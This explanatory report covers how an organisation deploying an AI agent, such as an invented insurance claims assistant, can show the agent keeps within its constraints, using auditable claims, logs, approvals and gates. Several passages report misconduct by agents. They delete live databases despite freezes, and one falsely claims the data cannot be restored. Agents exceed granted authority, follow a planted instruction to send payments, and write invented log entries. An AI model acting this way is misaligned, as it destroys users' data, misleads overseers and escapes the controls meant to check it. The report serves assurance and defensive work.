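# What evidence an organisation deploying an AI system can produce that the system stays within its constraints

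## What a deploying organisation controls and what it cannot see

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence did not build it. A bank, hospital or insurer typically rents a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text, from a firm such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The organisation accesses the model over the internet and adds its own instructions, documents and software. The *provider* is the firm that built the model and controls its training and updates. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system in its work and is answerable for that use.

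A *constraint* is a rule about what an AI system may, must or must not do. Constraints, such as a limit on the size of payments or a ban on disclosing medical records, can come from the deployer or from the law. Customers, regulators, insurers and buyers ask deployers to show that their systems stay within them. A deployer can offer evidence such as test results and logs, but it controls only some parts of the system and can inspect even fewer.

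Insurance companies are a typical case. When the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries, nearly two-thirds were using generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. They relied heavily on outside suppliers, either buying finished products or building on models that others had trained. *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, adds that 27% used such models without connecting them to their own documents or training them further, while another 21% trained the model further on their own data.

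### Who stands where

The supply chain for an AI system often includes more than two organisations. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes one for software that helps to select job applicants. A provider supplies a general-purpose model. A second company builds a recruitment application on top of it and delivers the application, with instructions for use, to a human resources department, which is the deployer. The department sees the application's output, oversees its operation and tells applicants what part AI played in the decision. It depends on the companies further up the chain for information about the model itself, and some of that information can be lost on the way.

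Other parties then come to the deployer with questions. A regulator wants to know whether the deployer meets its legal duties. An insurer that covers the deployer's own losses has to price the risk of a costly failure. A buyer, such as a business considering handing work to the deployer, wants something it can rely on before it signs. An auditor checks a claim against records, on behalf of the deployer or someone who has to trust it. These parties rarely watch the system at work, so much of what they learn about it comes from the deployer.

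### A claims assistant and its parts

A hypothetical insurance company uses an AI assistant to handle household claims. The assistant is built on a model that the company can access only through the provider's interface. It reads claims, looks up policies, answers customers, emails repair firms and pays out money.

The company is invented, but similar systems exist. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* describes a group of AI agents that handle Australian claims for spoiled food, which arrive in large numbers during natural catastrophes. 95% of these claims are for A$500 or less. Processing time for claims under that sum fell from around seven days to less than one day, and possible rejections go to experienced claims handlers. Another company account, Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, follows one customer's claim from filing to a final human review in under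 five minutes. Such systems are still a minority. DLA Piper counts 84 uses that involve agents, mostly at an early stage, among the 957 uses of generative AI in the EIOPA survey.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, divide the operation of an application like this into eight stages. A claim for a flooded kitchen would pass through them roughly as follows. The customer sends a message to ordinary software, which looks up the available tools and combines the message, the standing instructions and the list of tools into one long text for the model. The model may also draw on the customer's policy, the claim file and stored notes from earlier conversations. The model replies with text that may include a request to use a tool, such as paying £320 into a certain account. The software carries out the request, adds the result to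 the text and sends everything back to the model. This can repeat several times before the customer gets an answer.

The software that runs this loop is the *harness*. The model only produces a payment request. The harness turns that request into a payment, so other software can intervene between the two steps.

The *deployment* is the whole running system, and the company's hold on it varies from part to part.

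| Part | In the claims assistant | Can the company set it? | Can the company observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider's language model | Only by choosing among the versions on offer | Inputs and outputs only |
| Prompt | Standing instructions on cover, tone and limits | Yes | Yes |
| Documents | Policies, claim files, customers' letters, notes from earlier conversations | It decides what the assistant may fetch, but not what customers write | Yes |
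| Tools | Payments, email, the claims database | Yes | Its own tools, yes; a supplier's tool only in part |
| Permissions | Which accounts, mailboxes and files the assistant may use | Yes | Yes |
| Surroundings | Customers, fraudsters, repair firms, a storm that doubles the workload | No | In part |

Changing the model version, rewording the prompt or adding a tool creates a different deployment. Evidence about the old deployment applies to the new one only if someone can show that the change does not matter.

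The company cannot always see what the parts it controls are doing. It chooses its tools, but *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber security agencies, warns that tools may operate outside what the deployer monitors. For example, a repair-booking service connected to the company's assistant could pass on customers' details without leaving any trace in the company's records.

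### What the interface hides

The deployer has *black-box access* to the model, which means it can send inputs and read outputs. The outputs sometimes include the model's written reasoning (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). The deployer cannot see the model's internals, which include the weights (the numbers learned in training) and the activations (the values computed while the model works on an input). A tester with grey-box access can examine some of the internals, and one with white-box access can examine all of them and train the model further.

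*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds a category called outside-the-box access, which covers knowledge of how people built and deployed a system, including its code, training data, documentation, deployment details and internal test results. The insurance company has the deployment details, since it wrote the prompt and set the permissions, but it has almost no first-hand knowledge of how the model was built.

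Casper and colleagues point out that black-box access does not let a tester study a system's input and output filters separately from the rest of the system. If the assistant declines to discuss a neighbour's claim, the company cannot tell whether the model declined or the provider's filter blocked the answer, so it cannot tell what would happen if the provider changed the filter. The company also cannot compare model weights, so when it selects a model version by name, it relies on the provider's assurance that the name still refers to the same model.

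A deployer usually has less access to a model than the outside evaluators who test it before release. Charnock and colleagues explain that even black-box evaluators may get a version that does not refuse requests, or may have the safety filters switched off, so that they can see what the safeguards block. The deployer gets the commercial product with all its safeguards on, which makes it harder to find out what the model could do at its worst. This matters much less for judging the claims assistant, because customers use the version with safeguards too.

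### Why agents make the question harder

The claims assistant is an *agent*, which means it takes actions through tools. A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. Bad advice from a chatbot can still do damage if a customer acts on it, but when an agent makes a wrong payment, the money has already gone out by the time anybody reads about it.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate the danger with the example of an agent that manages purchasing. To save trouble, the organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's permissions, changes contracts and approves payments. No alarm goes off, and the logs look legitimate, because a trusted agent carried out every action.

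Agents are also hard to test. According to the same guidance, an agent may act differently on prompts that appear identical, because the model's output is partly random and because the rest of its context or its environment has changed. One good run is therefore weak evidence that the next will be good. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A claims assistant that moves money and reads customers' files does not fit that description well, so its deployer should expect close scrutiny.

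Agents are easier to check than chatbots in one respect. When an agent makes a payment, the bank records the amount and recipient, whether or not the agent does. How useful this record is depends on the constraint.

### Three constraints

The insurance company in the example has set three constraints for its assistant:

1. It never pays out more than £500 without staff approval.
2. A person approves every external email with an attachment before the assistant sends it.
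3. It never reveals one customer's information to another.

Software can enforce the payment limit because the amount is a number and the approval is a database entry. A program between the harness and the payment system can compare the two without interpreting the claim.

The email rule takes more work to check because no single record shows whether it was followed. The rule is modelled on a constructed case in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), in which a firm states that a person approves every external email. In March, the firm's agent sends a document to a press address after someone clicks a confirmation in the chat window. The mail gateway, the server through which all outgoing email passes, has a record of the delivery, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of a permission that covers it. An auditor who read only the agent's own log would find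 the confirmation and might well stop there. The auditor would need all three sources to see that the email went out without the approval that the firm's policy required.

Whether a reply breaks the confidentiality rule depends on its meaning. A reply such as "the family below you has already claimed for the same leak" contains no name or policy number, but it still reveals a customer's claim to the neighbour upstairs. Zhao lists rules of this kind, such as a ban on disclosing identifying information, among the things that cannot be decided from records alone. Some leaks do have ordinary engineering causes. Zhang and colleagues trace leaks between users to faults such as shared memory, reused context and document searches that reach files they should not, all of which the company can look for and fix. Those fixes do not cover cases where the assistant has two customers' details for a good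 reason, perhaps because both claims arise from one burst pipe, and has to word its reply carefully.

### Can it, has it, how likely is it?

"Our assistant does not disclose customers' information" could mean that the assistant cannot do so, has not done so yet, or rarely does. People confuse these claims, but each needs different evidence.

Whether the system *can* break a constraint depends on how it is built. Zhao observes that a configuration can show what an agent could do, while only the record of a run shows what it did. If the claims assistant's settings let it send email to any address and nothing checks outgoing messages, it can break the email rule, even if it never has. The settings don't show what it sent in March.

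An organisation's records limit how well it can tell whether the assistant has broken the constraint. For future use, it can only give a probability that the assistant will break the constraint, because the same prompt can lead to different actions, and it has to describe the use that the probability covers. Suppose the assistant handled 4,000 claims in a quiet spring without revealing anything it should not have. That is some evidence about the next quiet spring, but weaker evidence about a week of floods, when whole streets claim at once and the assistant has many neighbours' files open.

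Answering one of these questions only sometimes answers another. If the assistant cannot break a constraint, it has not done so and will not while the deployment stays the same. If it has broken one, it was able to. But a breach may be possible even if none is on record, and proving that it is possible does not establish how likely it is. The answer needed also depends on who is asking. A regulator investigating a complaint wants to know what happened, while an insurer setting a premium needs to know how often it will happen.

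The deployer has seven main kinds of evidence. Technical limits are software outside the model that blocks forbidden actions before they take effect. In an evaluation, the deployer runs the system on a set of test cases and counts the violations. A red-team report describes a deliberate attempt to make the system break its constraints. Logs record the system's actions as they happen. In monitoring, a person or a program examines live activity and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. A human approval is a staff member's consent to a particular action before it happens. The provider's documents describe how the provider built and tested the model and what it promises about the model.

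## What makes a claim about an AI system checkable

Suppose the insurance company announces that its claims assistant is safe. An auditor could not check this, because the company has not said what would count as unsafe, which version of the assistant it means, what period the claim covers or which records could prove it wrong. Collecting more logs would not help, because the auditor could not tell whether a late reply, a wrong payment or a leaked medical letter would count against the claim.

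Zhao calls a claim about an AI agent *auditable* when whoever makes it has fixed four things before anyone gives a verdict:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle the claim, with the name of whoever writes each one, and the auditor must be able to obtain them
- the decision rule, which turns the records into a verdict

Fixing them beforehand stops a company from choosing its records after reading them. The writers' names matter because trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it. Zhao adapted the definition from professional auditing. The international standard for audits of things other than past accounts, IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), lets a practitioner accept a job only if the criteria are suitable and the necessary evidence is likely to be available. (The IAASB is the board that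 sets international auditing standards.)

### Three verdicts

Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action in scope met a policy. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that at least one action broke the policy. It is *supported* if each action complied and there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

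If a policy requires prior approval but no log entry has a field for approvals, nobody can check compliance from the log, however many events it holds, as *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) makes the more general point that a record can answer a yes-or-no question only if its contents determine the answer. A plain log of actions may show that the assistant used a permission, but not whether someone had already revoked it. Such a log also cannot show whether information from one file ended up in a message. The claims assistant may read one neighbour's file and write to the other, both with permission, and the log would look the same whether or not the message disclosed anything from the file. Janssen has designed an experiment with panels of experts to test this account but has not reported results.

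### Six claims that companies make

Zhao applies the method to six common claims.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented." | Run records identify the model, the tool descriptions and each control, and these match the versions in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the controls around it |
| "Every external action is logged." | The log, including details such as recipients, matches an independent record in both directions | Whether some action bypassed every recorded route |
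| "A person approves every external transmission." | A separate server holds a permission that a person approved, that covers the action's details and that was valid at the time | What the approver understood, and who is legally responsible |
| "The agent follows policy P." | The policy text in force, applied to the records of actions and approvals | Rules about meaning, such as a ban on identifying people |
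| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." | Signatures match keys and a checkpoint that another party holds, and a record the agent does not write confirms completeness | That nobody could tamper with the log, and events that no second record covers |
| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege." | The tested object and tool version have names, each data source has a trivial baseline, and a rerun with fixed versions gives the same result | Whether the result carries over to a new deployment or new data |

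The claim about documentation is harder to support than it looks. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, covers only datasets and models. It leaves whole systems to future work because documentation practice for them is less mature. The insurance company could therefore fill in every field of the model template without mentioning the program that checks payments against the £500 limit.

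"Over-privilege" in the last claim means permissions broader than the task needs. Zhao illustrates the problem with such claims using CatchBench, a benchmark by the same research group that scores methods for spotting over-privilege in 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. One set of rules scores 0.654 out of 1 overall, but a method that flags every configuration scores 0.601, and the rules do slightly worse than this on two of the six sources. On another source, a rule that looks only at the order in which items appear gets a perfect score, so a high score there reflects how the researchers built the data. A company that reported only the overall score would leave out both the comparison with flagging everything and the results for individual sources.

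### One claim, five states of the evidence

Zhao's main example is the email case from the previous section, in which a firm states that a person approves every external email. Zhao invented the case for teaching and ran no agent. The case shows how the reasoning works, but the method's error rate is unknown because nobody has yet tested it on real or seeded violations.

Zhao begins by rewriting the firm's statement so that it can be audited. The new version covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March, under version 3 of policy P-7. The policy requires a *grant*, a permission issued by the firm's authorisation server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out. One grant can list several documents for the same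 recipient, so staff can approve a batch at once. This claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments.

Three records are relevant to the claim: the agent's own log, the authorisation server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. Zhao then varies what the auditor has access to.

Someone who has only the configuration cannot tell whether the claim about March is true. The settings allow the agent to email any address and include an approval step, but they contain no record of emails sent.

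On 4 March, the authorisation server logs a person's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logs an email under that approval at 10:02:14, and the gateway logs the delivery at 10:02:15. The recipient and the hash match in all three logs, so this email complied. Supporting the claim for all of March requires the same match for every other delivery that month.

The email to the press address was sent on 6 March after a confirmation click in the chat window. The agent logged the click under a user's account, but the authorisation server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no grant for the email. The missing grant contradicts the claim, but it does not establish whether the user meant to send the document.

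Another email has no grant reference in the agent's log, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The auditor cannot tell whether a grant existed, so they report the email as undecidable, not as a violation, and report the lost log as a failure of record-keeping.

**A signed log with an email missing.** The agent's log is validly signed, and each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so the auditor can verify the chain. The log lists three emails, but the email gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. No grant matches the fourth email, but nobody can tell who sent it, so it is undecidable too.

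The email to the press address is enough to contradict the March claim. If it had not been sent, the claim would still lack support until the auditor had matched every delivery to a grant.

### Tying an approval to an action

The chat-window confirmation fails because it is not tied to anything outside the agent's own software. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. They write that a click in the agent's own interface does not count as authorisation until it is tied to a permission that the authorisation server has issued. One way to do this is to send a notification to the person's phone, so that they approve the action outside the agent, which never handles their password.

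An approval also has to cover the details of the action. If an employee of the insurance company approves £520 for a plumber, that should not permit a payment of £5,200 to somebody else. Kasselman and colleagues describe transaction tokens, which are short-lived permissions that are valid for one transaction and stop working if anyone changes its details, such as the amount. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a set of legal rules for payment firms, likewise requires the code used for a customer's approval to be specific to the amount and the payee.

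The draft's minimum list of log fields includes the action requested but, as Zhao points out, not details such as the recipient, so a log could meet the list and still not show an auditor whether an approval covered the email that was sent. The draft also lets each deployer decide what the policy says. A working group has adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, which is still not a finished standard.

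### Why one exception is enough to refute a claim

In the email case, one message contradicted the claim, but many matching records could not yet support it. Zhao proves that this asymmetry holds generally under a simple model. In the model, the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own records. It may leave actions out, but it never records an action that did not happen. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter that record. The model also assumes that when the independent record shows an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.

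The argument then runs as follows.

1. An auditor who works from records alone must give the same verdict on any two histories that leave the same records.
2. A sound rule never calls a false claim supported or a true claim contradicted.
3. If the claim is true in one of those histories and false in the other, the only sound verdict is therefore "undecidable".
4. Take a month in which every email had approval. Now imagine the same month with one extra, unapproved email that the agent left out of its log. The agent's log is identical in both.
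5. Unless some other record would have revealed the extra email, no sound rule can call the claim supported.

Signatures do not help detect an omitted email, because the omission leaves the signed entries unchanged. Approvals have the same problem if only the agent's software records them, because the same records could exist even if nobody had approved anything.

Refuting the claim takes less evidence than confirming it. If the gateway records show that the agent sent an email, and a complete log of grants contains no grant for that email, then the claim is false in every history that fits those records, even if records of other emails are missing.

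An auditor can still support the claim by checking every email, since a month contains a limited number of them. But the auditor needs a record that would have shown any violation, and the agent's log cannot serve as that record. Even an independent record may not be enough, because Zhao's results give only necessary conditions. For example, a gateway cannot be relied on for a complete record if the agent can send email some other way.

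### What happens when the assumptions fail

The proof is short, so most of the doubt concerns its assumptions. In practice, a gateway may drop entries during a restart, which could lead an auditor to call a false claim supported. The auditor may also call a true claim contradicted if the authorisation server loses a grant. If the auditor allows for such errors, more histories fit the same records, so some verdicts that were certain become undecidable, and no undecidable verdict becomes certain.

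An auditor can then look for another source, such as the recipient's copy of the email. When sources conflict or seem unreliable, the IAASB requires a practitioner to work out what further checks would resolve the matter. An auditor who knows that the gateway misses about one email in 10,000 might also conclude that the claim is very probably true. Zhao's three verdicts don't include "very probably true", although it may be the best answer available.

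It also helps to know how many events the records should contain. In *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) measures coverage as the share of expected events that have a confirmed record. The number of expected events has to come from a source other than the log, or events missing from the log will be left out of both counts. Suppose the insurance company's claims database shows 310 repair orders that should each have gone out by email, and the gateway recorded 304 of them. Coverage is 98%, and the company has six emails to look for. Even 100% coverage would not rule out additional emails that nobody expected.

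Independence is also a matter of degree. In Zhao's case, the firm's IT department exports the gateway log and its identity team exports the grant log, so neither record comes from the team that runs the agent. This will not reassure a customer who distrusts the whole firm. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading an audit's independence by who is involved, which AI models they use and where the evidence comes from, then publishing the grades with the opinion. For example, a second AI agent built on the same model as the first adds little independence, since both may miss the same things.

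The audited party's log may contain invented actions, as in the experiments on logs that Zhao cites. A faulty harness could also add them without anyone intending to deceive. If an invented email appeared only in the agent's log, with no grant, an auditor could wrongly find a violation. Matching the log against the gateway's records in both directions catches this, because the gateway has no delivery that corresponds to the entry. Invented emails with invented approvals would not hide a real violation from a check against the gateway's records. They would do more damage to a claim about rates, such as "99% of emails had approval", because they could raise the percentage.

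Someone other than the account holder may also give an approval, perhaps a colleague at an unlocked computer. Kasselman and colleagues recommend sign-in methods that resist phishing, such as passkeys, and forbid giving the language model access to an agent's credentials. These measures make a false approval less likely, but it would look the same in the log as one from the account holder.

Checks on the form of a record cannot detect a false claim if the record is complete and consistent. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) made 164 faulty versions of three synthetic decision records, each with a single defect. A program that checked them against a standard format caught every version that lacked a required field and none of the others. It accepted a record whose claim, rule and scope were blank. Brandes added stricter checks, but a false record that was complete and consistent passed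 them all.

### Three strengths of claim

The March claim is about past events. Customers and insurers also want to know how the system will behave next month, and claims about future behaviour come in three strengths.

An *exact guarantee* holds on every run of a named deployment, under stated assumptions. The insurance company might guarantee that it makes no payment above £500 without staff approval, provided that every payment passes through its checking program and the program works correctly.

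A *suite result* is a count of violations on a named set of tests, such as "no disclosures in 600 test conversations". By itself, it does not show how the system behaves in other conversations, because the company may have written easy tests.

A *risk bound* is an upper limit on the probability of a violation, at a stated confidence and for a stated pattern of use. If the 600 conversations were a random sample of the assistant's normal work, and the company could recognise every disclosure, finding none would put the probability of a disclosure below about 0.5% per conversation, with 95% confidence. A probability just under that limit would still mean an average of almost 20 disclosures in 4,000 conversations.

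Repeated attempts make it even harder to infer risk from tests. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies evaluations in which an agent fails every attempt at a dangerous multi-step task. The agent may get many attempts once it is in use, and the danger depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. Suppose a task has three steps and the agent has a one-in-ten chance at each. It needs about 1,000 attempts on average if every failure sends it back to the start, but only about 28 if it keeps the steps it has completed.

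An organisation cannot read a bound on risk directly from its logs. Janssen's account of what can be learned from records covers only yes-or-no questions about particular events, and leaves out statistical properties of a system's behaviour. A March with no recorded violations helps to estimate April's risk only if the two months are alike.

### Safety cases and professional opinions

A *safety case* can look like an auditable claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines it as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The argument breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that rest on evidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives a worked example for a coding agent. Its main claim is that the probability of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. The example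 lists the conditions each step depends on and the findings that would defeat it. It concludes only that a case that the agent is ready for use could be made once the planned controls and evidence exist, not that the agent is ready now.

No single record could settle the claim a safety case makes, so reviewers have to judge the argument, including whether the tests measure the right thing. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that the organisation responsible for releasing a model write the case itself, define the system it covers and list the changes that would invalidate it. An auditable claim is much narrower and may serve as one piece of evidence in a safety case. For example, "Every payment above £500 in March had an approval" could support an argument that the payment controls work.

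In a professional assurance engagement under the IAASB's standard, an independent practitioner gathers evidence to increase other people's confidence in a statement. In a *reasonable assurance* engagement, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion. In a *limited assurance* engagement, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk of a wrong conclusion, and reports only whether anything found suggests a serious error.

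The practitioner must also consider *materiality*, roughly whether an error is large enough to matter to the people relying on the report. One unapproved email among thousands might not change a professional opinion, but it would contradict Zhao's claim. Zhao leaves out materiality, sampling and the auditor's independence, and does not present the verdicts as assurance opinions. An opinion may also rest on less verifiable evidence. The sample report in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) relies on interviews with the organisation's staff and documents it supplies.

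### The email rule, rewritten

To turn its second constraint, the one on external emails with attachments, into an auditable claim about November 2026, the insurance company could fill in Zhao's headings like this:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Email policy, version 1. Every email with an attachment to an address outside the company needs a grant that names the recipient and the hash of each attachment. A signed-in member of the claims staff must approve the grant before the email leaves. Grants that the assistant obtains for itself do not count. |
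| Actions and period | All such emails that the claims assistant sent from 1 to 30 November 2026, with a list of the model, prompt and tool versions in use |
| Records and writers | Assistant's log (the harness); grant log (the authorisation server, under the identity team); delivery log (the mail gateway, under the IT department) |
| Decision rule | Contradicted if the assistant sent any such email and a complete grant log has no matching grant. Supported if the delivery log is complete and every such email in it has a matching grant. Otherwise undecidable. |
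| Out of reach | Whether the approver read or understood the attachment |

For this to succeed, the company would have to do some work before November. The assistant needs its own email account, or the auditor will have the same problem as with the fourth email in Zhao's case. The servers' clocks need to agree closely, because only four seconds separated the approval from the delivery in that case. Every external email has to pass through the gateway. If the outside repair-booking service can email a customer's documents to a builder from its own servers, those emails won't appear in the delivery log, and the company must either close that route or state plainly that the claim excludes it.

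The gateway could also check for a grant before delivering each email, and hold back any email without one. The company would then prevent unapproved emails from being delivered, as well as finding them afterwards.

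## Limits enforced outside the model

A mail gateway that holds back every email without a grant works the same way whatever the model produces. A technical limit like this, which checks each action separately, is called a *gate*. Permissions are coarser and determine which accounts, files and tools the assistant can reach at all.

### A rule in the prompt is a request

The insurance company could instead write "never pay more than £500 without staff approval" in the prompt. The model processes that instruction along with the claim file and the customer's letters, and the instruction makes a forbidden request less likely. If the model still requests a £5,200 payment, nothing stops the harness from making it.

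Yu, Kim and Choi measured how often such rules fail in *NOMOS* (2026). They ran a small, freely downloadable model as a customer service agent for a simulated airline and a simulated shop, with the full company policy in its prompt. The agent broke the policy in 66.3% of its changes to the airline's records and 30.8% of its changes to the shop's. Its most common fault was making a change without the customer's confirmation. If one "yes" can cover several changes, the rates fall to 36.8% and 13.6%. On the stricter count, where each change needs its own confirmation, a gate cut the rates to 2.6% and 6.9%.

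Such violations are easy to miss. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested another small model on the same airline benchmark, and 78% of its failures left the database wrong without an error message. Their gates also intervened in 43 of 250 runs with the much stronger GPT-5.2. Both models are now old, but the problem persists. An October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon, described in SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), found that agents exceeded the authority users had given them in 19.2% of runs.

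### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, despite a "code and action freeze" and explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The freeze had not removed the agent's ability to delete live data. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he recovered the data himself.

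Replit began automatically separating customers' development databases from their live ones. Tom's Hardware quotes Replit's chief executive as saying the change was "to prevent this categorically", which rewording the freeze instruction could not have done.

In April 2026 the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident under the username lifeof_jer in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A single request to the hosting company, Railway, removed the data and the backups in nine seconds. Afterwards the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

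TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway's interface required no confirmation, the backups were stored on the same volume as the live data, and the access tokens' broad permissions let the agent reach from one environment into another. An auditor could have found all of this by reading the configuration before the agent ran.

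### What a gate does with a proposed payment

Suppose the model asks to pay a plumber £520.

1. The harness passes the request to the gate, not to the payment system. The request names the tool, the amount, the payee and the claim.
2. The gate looks up the facts it needs, here the approvals on that claim. It takes them from the company's databases and never from the model's text, so a sentence such as "the manager has already approved this" has no effect.
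3. The gate compares the request with the policy in force, say version 4. Under that version, a payment above £500 needs an unused staff approval for the same claim, payee and amount.
4. If an approval matches, the gate marks it as used and releases the payment. If none does, the gate either refuses or puts the request in a staff member's queue. A refusal goes back to the model with the reason, so that the model can propose something else.
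5. The gate records the request, the facts, the policy version and the decision.

Yu and colleagues' gate works much like this, except that it can only allow or refuse an action. Each confirmation covers one attempt. In one run, a customer confirmed a booking, the attempt failed because of a formatting error, and the gate blocked the agent when it retried without asking the customer again.

Each decision took about three microseconds and needed no language model. The same inputs always give the same decision, so an auditor with the record from step 5 can rerun the policy and check the result. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) adds a safeguard for the facts, in which the system that vouches for each one signs it, ties it to one requested action and gives it an expiry time.

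### When the guarantee is exact

With a gate, the company can make a claim about every future payment without testing the model, but the claim holds only under certain conditions.

**Every payment has to pass the gate.** The long-standing term for this in computer security is *complete mediation*, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) applies it to each step an agent takes. The assistant must not hold its own bank credentials. The company also has to look for other ways money could leave, such as a refund tool, a voucher, or a repair-booking service that charges the company's account.

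**The facts that the gate checks must still be true when the payment goes through.** A manager might withdraw an approval just after the gate has read it, or two requests might arrive together and both use the same approval. Expiry times shorten the gap between the check and the payment but don't eliminate it. The company can prevent double use by checking the approval and marking it as used in one database step that no other request can interrupt. It also has to send the bank exactly the amount and payee that the gate checked.

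The records a gate relies on also need protecting. Yu and colleagues' banking gate treats anyone in the account's transaction history as trusted, and they warn that an attacker could get into that history by sending the account an unsolicited payment. They did not test this attack.

The written policy has to match what the company intended. A limit of £500 per payment, for example, still allows two payments of £300 for the same damage. In the banking tests, one agent followed an attacker's planted instruction and sent $10,000 four times. The gate let all four payments through because the policy allowed payments to payees in the history.

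Translating a written policy into software can also introduce errors. Yu and colleagues used a language model to translate policies, including one that told a telephone company's agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The resulting rule banned payment requests whenever a bill was overdue, which is when the company would send one. The researchers caught the mistake by replaying old conversations through the rule, which refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had been successful.

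The company must also decide what happens when the gate fails. Reddy and colleagues' gates let the action through if they crash, to avoid blocking legitimate work. A payment gate with an exact guarantee must block the payment instead. The wording of a rule also affects what happens in a failure. If the fraud list fails to load, "block payees on the fraud list" lets everyone through, while "pay only those who have passed the fraud check" blocks everyone.

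Narrow claims about enforced limits are still useful. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 testing practices and found that they do not support broad claims about how an agent system behaves. They thought that evidence could support some narrower claims, given mature methods, including claims about limits that software enforces while the system runs.

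### What the company can hand over

| Evidence | In the claims assistant | What it supports | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission list | Accounts, mailboxes, files and tools within reach | What the assistant could do | What it did |
| Versioned policy | The exact rules the gate ran, with dates | Which rule applied on a given day | Whether the rule matches the company's intention |
| Record of refusals | Each refused request, with the rule and the facts | That the gate was working, and what it stopped | Requests that never reached the gate |
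| Tests of forbidden actions | Attempts to pay £500.01 without approval or to reuse an approval | That the gate refuses these cases | Routes that nobody tried |
| Change history | Who changed the policy, permissions or tools, and when | That the same limits applied throughout the period | Changes made outside the system that keeps the history |

A tester can test the gate without the model by sending it requests directly: payments of £500.00 and £500.01, an expired approval, and an approval for a different plumber. One attempt at each is enough, because the gate's decision does not vary. The tester should repeat the test of two simultaneous requests many times, however, because the result may depend on timing. Separate tests should try to reach the payment system without going through the gate.

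Refusals also show how much the system depends on the gate to stay within its constraints. In Yu and colleagues' airline tests, the gate refused 226 requests, 61% of them because the customer had not confirmed the change. A record with no refusals could mean that the assistant never tried to break the rule, or that its payments bypass the gate.

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) recommends naming the evidence and a responsible owner for each rule. In its example of a purchasing agent that needs approval for purchases above €5,000, the evidence is an approval token, the requester's identity, a timestamp and a log that nobody can alter.

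### What a gate cannot do

A gate acts only when the model proposes an action. If the insurance company must acknowledge every claim within five days, the gate can stop the assistant from closing a claim until the acknowledgement letter has gone out, but the model or a person still has to write the letter. A refusal also does not ensure that the agent finds a permitted way to finish its task. In one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

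A gate also does not improve the decisions it permits. It will release £480 to the wrong builder or for a fraudulent claim. Salfeld-Nebgen points out that an agent can break a harmful goal into steps that each satisfy the rules. Tallam proposes gates that take account of the agent's earlier actions in the session. These would catch some of these sequences, but Tallam has not yet tested the full design on a live agent.

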